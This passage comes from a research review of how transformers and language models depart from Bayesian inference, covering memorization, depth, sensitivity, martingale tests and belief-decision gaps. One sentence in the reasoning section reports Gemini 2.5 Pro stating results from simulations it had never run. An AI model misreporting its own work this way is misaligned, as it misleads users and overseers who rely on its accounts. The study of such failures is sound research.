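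The networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, a network first generalized and later switched to memorizing. It is surprising at first that training ever finds the generalizing predictor, since the memorizing one almost always has the lower training loss.

### Trading loss against complexity

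Wurgaft and colleagues answer with a version of resource-rational analysis that penalizes complex solutions. Neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The generalizing predictor is a short program, while the memorizing predictor also needs a table of every training urn, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks *D*.

The paper treats training itself as Bayesian updating between the two predictors. A predictor *Q* starts with a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where *K* is its complexity and β sets how strongly the network penalizes complexity. Each training step then adds evidence for whichever predictor has the lower loss. Networks learn with diminishing returns, so *N* steps add evidence in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of *N*. The log odds in favour of memorizing are therefore

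$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta\big).$$

Here Δ*L* is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss, γ is a scaling constant, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the two complexities. True complexity cannot be computed, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard programs and used the smallest file size instead.

The network's predicted belief is a mixture of the two predictors' beliefs. The memorizing predictor gets a weight of

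$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

and the generalizing predictor gets the rest. After five red and five blue balls, for example, a network with η = 0 should give red a probability of 45%, and one with η = 2 should give it about 41%. The formula therefore predicts the size of an error as well as its direction.

The researchers fitted α, β and γ, the only adjustable parameters, to 80% of the combinations of *N* and *D* from 11 training runs with 4 to 4,096 tasks, and kept the other 20% for testing. They report a near-perfect match on both parts. When they repeated this for 72 combinations of task, network width, sequence length and number of dimensions, R² averaged 0.97 for regression, rank correlation averaged 0.97 for the urns, and agreement averaged 0.92 for classification.

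Any mixture of the two predictors will fit well where they nearly agree, so a better test is whether the formula predicts the right mixture. The weight it gave the memorizing predictor correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the network's behaviour was to that predictor.

The formula also made a new prediction. Setting η to zero gives the number of steps at which a network should switch from generalizing to memorizing:

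$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

The switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks, because more tasks increase the complexity gap and shrink the loss advantage, and the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap and halving the loss advantage would multiply the switching time by 16. The urn networks showed this pattern. The researchers trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but allowed 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. These last two networks switched later than predicted.

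This is probably the closest any work has come to forecasting a trained network's beliefs in advance, but the architecture plays a small part in the forecast. Wider networks memorized more, and β, which is smaller for networks that memorize more, fell exponentially with width. But the researchers measured β by fitting the network's outputs instead of deriving it from the width. They also had to know the two candidate predictors beforehand. The formula doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. The researchers tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, so its accuracy on new urns, where memorizing causes the worst errors, is unknown.

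### Learning speed, luck and capacity

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the networks' internals to find what sets the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of *K* ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a transformer can generalize by counting what has followed the current state so far in the sequence, or it can memorize the chains, identify which one produced the sequence, and use that chain's memorized probabilities.

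These strategies use different circuits. In the generalizing strategy, the second attention layer acts as an induction head, which finds earlier copies of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. In the memorizing strategy, the same layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into one vector that identifies the chain, and the final MLP turns this vector into a prediction. When the researchers replaced the vector for chain A with the vector for chain B, the network predicted as if the sequence came from chain B.

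When *K*, the number of training chains, was below about 94, the networks memorized without ever learning to count transitions. Above that number they generalized first, but those trained on fewer than roughly 7,000 chains would eventually switch to memorizing. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a different measurement gave about 5,000.

The lower boundary depends on how quickly each of the two circuits develops. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output and then receives more of the training signal. When the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, the boundary rose about twofold. When they gave the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorizing, the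 boundary rose tenfold.

Which approximation a network learns also depends on chance. With 94 chains, the researchers trained 64 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had not formed one after 50,000 steps. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for the starting weights, so it can't predict which approximation a particular network will learn near a boundary between them.

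The upper boundary probably comes from the architecture. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP cut the number of chains at the boundary by a factor of ten. The boundary also rose roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain.

### When extra layers improve inference

The value of depth also depends on the training tasks. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) compared one-layer and multi-layer networks that could pass on the same total amount of information. For instance, a deep network could collect one number from the examples in each of eight layers, while a shallow one collected eight numbers at once. The networks again had to infer hidden regression weights.

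Depth should not help under a Gaussian prior (a bell curve), because the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on what the network measured but not on the result. The network can therefore choose all its measurements in advance.

Suppose the hidden weights correspond to one of the 256 endpoints of a branching path with eight forks. Once a layer has identified a left turn at the first fork, the next layer can ignore everything on the right. A one-layer network has to fix its measurements before any turn has been identified. At the paper's noise level, a simple step-by-step strategy can identify between five and six turns before noise hides the rest, compared with about three for a one-layer strategy that measures a whole level of the tree at a time.

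Trained networks matched both predictions. Depth made almost no difference with the Gaussian prior. With the branching prior, the deep network had a lower error than the best one-shot strategy the researchers could find. The researchers also made the network use measurements it had chosen for one path on a different path. This caused large errors when the paths diverged early and the swap began in an early layer, which suggests that later layers depend on the results of earlier ones.

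But the deep network still did worse than the simple step-by-step strategy. Raj and Reddy ruled out a shortage of examples and weak MLPs as causes. It is still unclear whether the remaining gap comes from training or from some other feature of the design. A forecast that assumed the network used the best available strategy would have underestimated its error.

### Functions that training rarely finds

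Training can miss a solution that the architecture allows, as it does with PARITY, because that solution sits in a very steep minimum. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin measure this steepness as sharpness, the average squared change in a network's output after a tiny random change to its weights.

Hahn and Rofin relate sharpness to average sensitivity, the average number of single-digit flips that change the answer. For a wide network whose outputs are +1 or −1, they prove that on very long inputs

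$$\text{sharpness}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}.$$

For PARITY, the bound is close to 1, the same change that would result if the altered network output 0 for every input, favouring neither answer. For Majority, the bound shrinks towards zero. In networks trained on inputs of 4 to 30 digits, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, while for the other functions sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose.

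A learner also gains nothing on PARITY from using only some of the digits. Someone who knows nine of ten random digits still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether the number of ones is odd. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) identifies this as the central obstacle, because the task doesn't break down into simpler correlations that a model could learn one at a time. Writing out a running answer removes the problem, since each step then depends only on one new digit and the previous answer. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness stayed low with written steps even at lengths of around 300.

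The same theory predicts the direction of some errors. If a network has seen a function's outputs for only some inputs, its guesses for the rest should be less sensitive to changes in the input than the true outputs are. Hahn and Rofin tested this on random functions of ten binary digits, training each network on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the bias was stronger with fewer examples. So a network's beliefs about unfamiliar cases should change too little when a single decisive detail changes.

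Noisy data can reinforce this bias. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if three digits are all ones, and noise has a 30% chance of flipping each digit before the network sees it. Even when the network sees three ones, the chance that the original digits were all ones is only 0.7³, or 34%, so the best rule is to always answer "no". This rule has a sensitivity of zero, and a network that learns it will be wrong when it sees three ones without noise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) proves that the best rule for noisy data is, on average, less sensitive than the true function, and finds that transformers generally fail to recover the true function.

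A forecast based on sensitivity still depends on which measure of sensitivity it uses. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* bases its theory on the least sensitive input. When the task is to report the first digit, every input has some sensitivity, because flipping that digit always changes the answer. The theory therefore predicts that transformers effectively can't learn this task, but at practical lengths they learn it easily. Average sensitivity gives the correct prediction, since it is only 1 for this task. Hahn and Rofin's bound also holds only in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the solutions available to training, not the path that training takes.

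### A shortcut on majority trees

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) reports an experiment that shows what a network may learn in place of a difficult function. The paper is about models of what students know, where mastering one concept depends on mastering several simpler ones. It represents this dependence as a tree that groups digits in threes, replaces each group with its majority digit, and repeats the process until one digit remains.

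The final result can differ from the overall majority. With nine digits grouped as 110, 110 and 000, the majority in each of the first two groups is one, so the answer is one even though only four of the nine digits are ones. A network that only counts the ones can't distinguish this arrangement from any other with four ones. The answer is one in 27 of those 126 arrangements, so the network's best belief that the answer is one is 21%, even for 110, 110, 000, where the correct belief is 100%.

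Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on larger trees and compared them with a small network that received only the number of ones.

| Rounds of voting | Digits | Transformer | Count only | Transformer also trained on intermediate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 81 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 99.36% |
| 5 | 243 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| 6 | 729 | 68.4% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

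The transformers matched the counting network almost exactly. Shuffling the digits didn't change their accuracy, so they were evidently ignoring the groups. Adding markers to show where each group ended made no difference. Accuracy rose only when the researchers also trained the transformers to report the result of each group's vote at those markers.

For three and four rounds, these results rule out the architecture as the cause of the shortcut, since the same layers solved the task with better training. For six rounds, the cause could be too few layers, too little training or both. Circuit theory doesn't settle the question, because the voting task is in NC1 but nobody has proved that it lies outside TC0.

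Once the shortcut is known, an analyst can still predict the error in detail by calculating the belief that the count alone supports, as in the nine-digit example. The analyst can then say which inputs will mislead the network and by how much. But no theory predicted beforehand which shortcut the network would use.

### When repeated evidence leaves no trace

Sometimes the architecture determines the error, whatever the training. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained a transformer to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads, where every chance from 1% to 99% was equally likely. After one head, the ideal probability of another is 66%, and after ten heads in a row it is 91%. The network gave the same answer however many heads in a row it was given.

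This transformer received no information about the order of its inputs, so every flip that landed heads produced the same vector. Attention averages these vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The network therefore has to underreact as a run of identical observations grows.

The paper also reports errors with less obvious causes. The researchers trained networks on wavy curves and sloping lines, then showed them waves that sloped. As the slope increased, the eight best networks all overestimated the height of the waves relative to the exact posterior. An error shared by eight separately trained networks suggests a bias in the architecture, but nobody has derived that bias. In another test, the networks followed the posterior on typical data but copied the nearest example when the data became very improbable under the prior. Ideal inference predicted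 the networks' outputs well only for inputs like those in training.

### Forecasts from the training objective

What a model was trained to do can also help predict its errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would keep some of a text predictor's tendencies when used for other purposes. They predicted that language models would be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is probable text, and when the input is too, with the answer's probability mattering more than the input's. They expected these effects even in tasks with a single correct answer that doesn't depend on how probable the text is.

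Bayes' rule shows why a model could be more likely to err when the correct answer is improbable. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and its imperfect calculation favours the correct but rare word by 4 to 1 over a word that is ten times as common in that position. The combined odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of the wrong word, so the error is towards ordinary-sounding text.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. These are some of GPT-4's accuracies:

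| Task | What differed | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text by shifting letters 13 places | Input | 21% | 11% |

Shifting each letter by 13 places is a common way to hide text online, more than 100 times as common as shifting by 12. When the shift was 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, but when the shift was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

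These forecasts give the direction of an error and the condition under which it occurs, but not its size. They also appear in the same paper as their tests, as in much of this field. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) avoids that weakness by later testing OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. On many of the tasks, o1 was much more accurate than earlier models, but it was still better in the more probable cases. Because the size of the error changed with training even though its direction stayed the same, the accuracies of models from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to its size in current models.

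McCoy and colleagues list architecture as one of three influences on a model, alongside the training task and training text, but their three main predictions would apply to almost any statistical text predictor. This makes the predictions robust, but it also means they can't show which errors a new architecture would remove.

### Why models guess

Later training changes what a model does with an uncertain belief. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues argue that these falsehoods persist because grading gives no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that score answers this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and MMLU-Pro. It also says that people who rate answers for training often prefer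 confident ones.

The scoring rule determines when a guess pays. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with confidence *p* gains on average by answering if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests.

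Training can make two models with identical beliefs behave differently, and a limit on inference would not explain the difference. At 60% confidence, a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers should guess, while one trained with a three-point penalty should say it doesn't know.

### What a forecaster needs besides the architecture

The coin experiment is unusual because the architecture alone determines the error. In the other cases, a forecaster also needs to know the training distribution, especially how many distinct tasks it contains, because this determines whether a network memorizes urns or generalizes. The amount of training also matters, because the same network can give a good answer about a new urn at one point in training and a bad one later.

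The forecaster also has to know what the loss rewards. Liu and colleagues' network did not use the groups of digits until the training loss included the intermediate votes. To forecast a model's statements, the forecaster also needs the scoring rule used in later training. Near a boundary like the one at 94 chains, the forecaster can still give only the odds of each outcome, because the result can depend on the random starting weights.

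For small networks, researchers can control or record everything on this list. For commercial language models, outsiders usually know the basic training objective but not the full training text or the rewards used in later training. They can still measure an approximation in one model and forecast that its errors will recur in similar cases. Such a forecast may be useful, but it is based on observed behaviour, not on the architecture.

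## How far language models depart from Bayes and whether theory predicted it

Wurgaft and colleagues could calculate the ideal prediction for every urn because they had built the urns. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, so researchers test language models in two other ways. Some describe a small invented world to the model and compare its answers with the exact posterior. Others ask the model several related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. The second method doesn't require researchers to know the correct answers, but it can't detect beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

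### The martingale test

A coherent reasoner's expected future belief in any statement equals her present belief. If she expects new evidence to raise that belief on average, she should raise it now.

Suppose every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at first, and the first flip lands heads. Bayes' rule puts the chance of another head at 2/3. If the next flip is a head, the belief rises to 3/4, and if it is a tail, the belief falls to 1/2. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

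$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac34+\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23 .$$

Statisticians call a series of beliefs with this property a martingale. If the belief instead rose to 85% after a head, the average would be 73%. The reasoner could then become more confident of heads just by imagining flips.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) proposed a test of whether language models learn from context in a Bayesian way. In their example, a drug company halfway through a trial of 100 patients has a model fill in the other 50 results. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so a Bayesian model's average prediction for a patient shouldn't depend on how many others it has filled in first. Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial problems with known answers. In one of their main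 examples, predictions were stable over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones. They concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

The test can miss large errors. A model that always answers 50% passes it, and so does an ideal reasoner with an absurd prior. The test is also weak at detecting underreaction to evidence. In the game where 90% of the chips in bag A and 10% of those in bag B are red, suppose a player starts with an 80% belief in bag A and gives evidence half its proper weight. A blue chip lowers her belief to 57%, when it should fall to 31%. But before she draws, the expected value of her next belief is 83%, only three points above her current one. If she starts at 50%, the expected value is also 50%, so the test detects no error.

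Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt. The model's own answers contain no new evidence, so the average probability of each option should stay the same. On a commonsense question, the average drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given to the plain question removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning Llama and OLMo-3-7B so that their early predictions matched their later ones also reduced it.

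The instruction to repeat answers may have caused some of the problem. Llama's accuracy on commonsense questions was 78% when it was asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues averaged its repeated answers. With five starting answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%. Reducing drift didn't always make confidence more accurate. On the same questions, the starting answers raised the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.13 to 0.20, while starting answers and fine-tuning together lowered it to 0.07.

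### Correct updates from wrong numbers

Another approach is to ask a model for its prior and likelihoods, apply Bayes' rule to them and compare the result with the model's own updated belief. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) call the difference the information processing gap in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. Some ways of presenting evidence to the models produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced ones that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often gave better results on the task.

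A model's answer can be correct even when it is inconsistent with the model's own estimates. In the mammogram problem, suppose a model gives the correct 1% prevalence and 90% detection rate but estimates that 30% of healthy women test positive, when the true figure is 9%. Bayes' rule applied to its estimates gives a 2.9% chance of cancer after a positive test. If the model instead answers that the chance is 9%, it is correct, because the true rates give a chance of about 9%.

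Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Gupta, Corona and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about coin flips in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that language models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and that the remaining errors came mainly from poor priors. None of the architectural theories predicts a poor prior, which is more likely to come from the training data.

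### Invented proteins and 20 Questions

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a test with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with invented names so that the answers can't be in the training data. The prompt gives the model the prior and every other probability it needs to calculate the posterior. In a second test, the model plays 20 Questions to identify an animal, and the researchers calculated the reference belief from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal.

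Five open models, including Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B, were run 40 times in each environment. When they had to answer without reasoning, all five diverged from the reference after a few experiments. By the end, an ideal player that chose its own experiments gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points more probability than any model did.

The researchers used the KL divergence from the reference to the model's belief, which is very sensitive to beliefs near zero. They replaced zeros with one in a million. If a model assigns zero probability to a class that the reference gives 10%, this alone adds about 1.15 to the divergence, so a few such errors could account for much of a high average.

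The errors in ProteinWorld had no common direction. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much probability in some cases and too little in others. Errors in poker had a clearer direction. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about an opponent's hand. These were slightly closer to a posterior based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions. Computation-limited updating predicts this underreaction to the opponent's actions, but it can't produce the severe neglect of base rates that Ilanyan and Jain also report.

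When Filbry and colleagues turned on reasoning for the three models that supported it, the divergence in the simpler version of ProteinWorld fell to nearly zero, however many experiments the models had seen. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, and the models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens. Reasoning helped less in 20 Questions, but Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

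This result doesn't confirm the theory about depth, even though written steps add rounds of computation. Once the likelihoods are known, the posterior only requires multiplying them, in any order. Circuits of constant depth can multiply a list of numbers, so circuit theory gives no reason why a single pass must fail here. The models may have too few layers for the arithmetic, or training may never have taught them to do it in one pass.

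Reasoning alone was not enough in a harder version, where the likelihoods have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but then reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal player.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for probabilities that would lead a bettor into a guaranteed loss, for example because the chances of all the possible outcomes add up to 110%. They tested 30 scenarios on each of three models. When the probabilities came from separate conversations, most violation rates were above 50%. When asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B failed in only one of the 30. Much of the incoherence therefore came from asking in separate conversations, where the model could not see its earlier answers.

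### Beliefs that don't match decisions

A model can state the right probability and still make the wrong decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two problems. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 70%, and the true chance is 75%. A model that states 65% and withholds treatment has a belief problem. A model that states 75% and also withholds it has a decision problem. If *L*(*a*) is the expected loss of an action under the true posterior,

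$$L(\hat a)-L(a^*)=\underbrace{L(a^{\hat p})-L(a^*)}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\hat a)-L(a^{\hat p})}_{\text{decision loss}},$$

where *a*\* is the best action, *â* is the model's action and $a^{\hat p}$ is the best action given the belief it stated. The second term can be negative, because a model sometimes acts better than its stated belief would justify.

Sun and colleagues gave models records of past cases and asked about a new one. They tested GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. None of the three made serious errors when each case had one feature or none. With five features and 300 records, Gemini and Claude did make such errors, mostly because their beliefs were wrong.

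Some of that belief loss may reflect a reasonable difference in assumptions. The true probability depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not include this fact. When the researchers instead defined the true probability by which features were present, the belief loss fell.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made errors that led to losses even when the cases had no features. The correct belief is then the share of positive outcomes among 50 records, so this is a counting task, which is hard to do in an immediate answer according to the bandwidth theory. But most of the loss came from choosing an action. An approximate count is usually good enough, since miscounting by two changes the probability by only four percentage points. When the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 still chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably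 with reasoning.

Training can also improve beliefs and decisions separately. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding only accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve decisions, and that rewarding only good decisions did not make the stated beliefs more accurate.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model's stated belief explains its decisions. Their test assumes nothing about which outcomes the model favours. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30% for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions contain information about the disease that its stated probability leaves out.

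GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout all failed the test on each of four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task. Predicting the disease from a model's decision and stated belief together, rather than from the stated belief alone, reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. A second test checked whether decisions shifted consistently towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability of disease rose. Only Llama clearly failed this test, on one task.

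Rounding could explain part of the first result. If a model's underlying estimates for two patients are 27% and 33% but it states 30% for both, its decisions can still reflect the difference. The stated probabilities would then be imprecise, but this would not show that the model reasons badly. Models that did well on these tests could still give probabilities that were inconsistent with one another.

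### Errors that change with the question

A prediction about a model's errors has to specify how its beliefs will be measured. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum averaged 0.74 when the researchers took them from the model's first output token and 1.05 when the model stated them as numbers, so the direction of the bias depended on the method. With the first-token method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

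*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models could pick the right answer to a probability question even when their next-token probabilities did not match it.

The results from Li and colleagues are also a new test of the Bayesian Sampler. That model and the rival noise model both predict that the probabilities given to a statement and its negation are pulled towards 50% by equal amounts, so the two should still sum to exactly 1 on average. Stated probabilities are the fairer comparison because both models describe stated judgments. These sum to 1.05, which is close to the prediction, but the confidence interval excludes 1.

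A model's answer can also depend on the order of the questions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. After learning that one of them had performed surgery, the models estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. In nearly every trial, the models also estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the correct answer 100%. All 210 of Claude's answers were 100% when it gave the nurse estimate first, but its median answer was 95% when it gave that estimate afterwards. The difference can be explained without any limit on layers or memory, because the nurse estimate was in the prompt only when Claude had given it first.

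### What Bayesian fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to test whether the architecture causes an error. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which the user preferred. The user's preferences stay the same, so an exact Bayesian assistant can update its beliefs about them after each round.

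Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* compares three versions of Gemma-2 9B. The original chose the same flight as the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. A version fine-tuned on the users' true choices agreed with the assistant 69% of the time, and one fine-tuned on the assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The paper also reports that training on the recommendations was consistently better than training on the true choices.

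Models learn more from the assistant's guesses than from the correct answers. In the early rounds, the user's true choice depends partly on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, and the assistant's recommendation leaves out this unpredictable part. With unlimited data and perfect training, cross-entropy on the true choices would also lead towards the posterior predictive, though the match with the assistant wouldn't be exact, because the assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, which isn't always the most likely choice. The 15-point difference between the fine-tuned models therefore probably comes mostly from training.

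Tsvilodub and colleagues then read each model's beliefs about the user from its activations and calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. Agreement with the assistant rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained one. The first model had failed to use some of the information in its activations, while the second used nearly all of it and its remaining errors came mainly from imperfect beliefs.

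Changing the Bayesian-trained model's internal beliefs changed its recommendations in roughly the expected way, but only when the researchers changed them across many tokens and several layers. They also blocked some of its attention connections, and agreement fell to 68% when the model could only gather all the evidence at once and to 56% when it could only update round by round. This weakly supports the view that attention combines evidence from many positions in parallel, though both restrictions impaired the model considerably.

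### What an error's removal implies

If fine-tuning removes an error without changing the architecture, the architecture did not force that error, because the same network can avoid it with different weights. By this reasoning, most of the original Gemma's disagreement with the Bayesian assistant and much of Llama's drift came from training.

The conclusion applies only to inputs like those in the test. A model that updates well over five rounds might still fail over 500, and circuit theory concerns this kind of growth in input length. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* also argues that pretraining only weakly constrains what a model does with prompts unlike its training data.

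A small network may also be able to avoid each error separately but not all of them together. In the two-bag game, retraining the network on strong games would only move its error to the weak ones. A researcher who tested only the strong games would wrongly conclude that the architecture did not contribute to the error. Ruling out the same shift in Gemma would require checking whether the fine-tuning made its beliefs worse on other tasks.

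The Bayesian-trained model still disagreed with the assistant in 16% of cases, but Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that more or better fine-tuning might close the gap, so the disagreement doesn't reveal an architectural limit. Even when fine-tuning succeeds, the architecture may have contributed to the original error, because a design can make a good solution unlikely under ordinary training, as it does with PARITY.

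An error that disappears with written reasoning may still come from a limit on what the model can do in one pass, because reasoning gives it more computation. The ProteinWorld results are compatible with such a limit. Fine-tuning the same models to state ProteinWorld posteriors immediately would help settle whether it exists. If their errors disappeared even on longer lists of experiments, a lack of layers could not explain the errors at those lengths.

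### How much of the error is systematic

All these theories concern errors that recur, but a model can also give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error comes from this variation. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, which remains after averaging the answers, and variance, which averaging reduces.

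Suppose a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model's average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below a perfect score. The squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so variance makes up 60% of the mean squared error. If the model always picked the wrong answer, the error would be all bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and software problems. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions often take more reasoning can't be the whole explanation. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models.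 On the hardest questions, the share stayed constant or grew with model size, although that trend was noisy.

The researchers also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the 60% example, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance to 0.0075 and leave the squared bias at 0.16. Anyone testing a forecast of systematic error should therefore average many answers first.

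Bias in this sense is broader than systematic error. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and always gives an unrelated wrong answer to another, its bias is large on both, but the two errors may share no pattern that a theory could predict. Variance can also be partly predictable, since the sampling accounts predict how widely repeated judgments will spread. This study tested models from 2025 on questions with definite answers instead of posteriors, so the exact proportions may not apply to belief updating in current models.

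### How the predictions did

The table compares the main predictions with the evidence. Training data, later training or the wording of the prompt counts as a rival explanation if it could account for the result about as well.

| Basis | Prediction | Made before the test? | What researchers observed | Does a rival fit as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Immediate answers fail on long updates in which order matters, and written steps help | Yes for the direction, but the length at which networks fail came from measurements | Small networks needed more layers for longer sequences; Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning removed most errors on a different kind of task | Not for the small networks; possibly for language models |
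| Attention | One layer adds up evidence that Bayes' rule would multiply | Partly, because the pattern in the attention weights suggested the theory | One-layer networks formed additive beliefs but mostly corrected them before the output | Not for those networks; no equivalent forecast exists for large models |
| Memory | Networks with a fixed-size state have trouble recalling facts | Yes | Mamba learned recall more slowly than a transformer, and an LSTM failed | Yes for the LSTM, which seems to have failed in training |
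| Bandwidth | Immediate answers fail on majority counts, number matching and path finding | Yes for GPT-5.2 | Accuracy fell to chance without reasoning | Partly, because training may determine how much of the available bandwidth a model uses |
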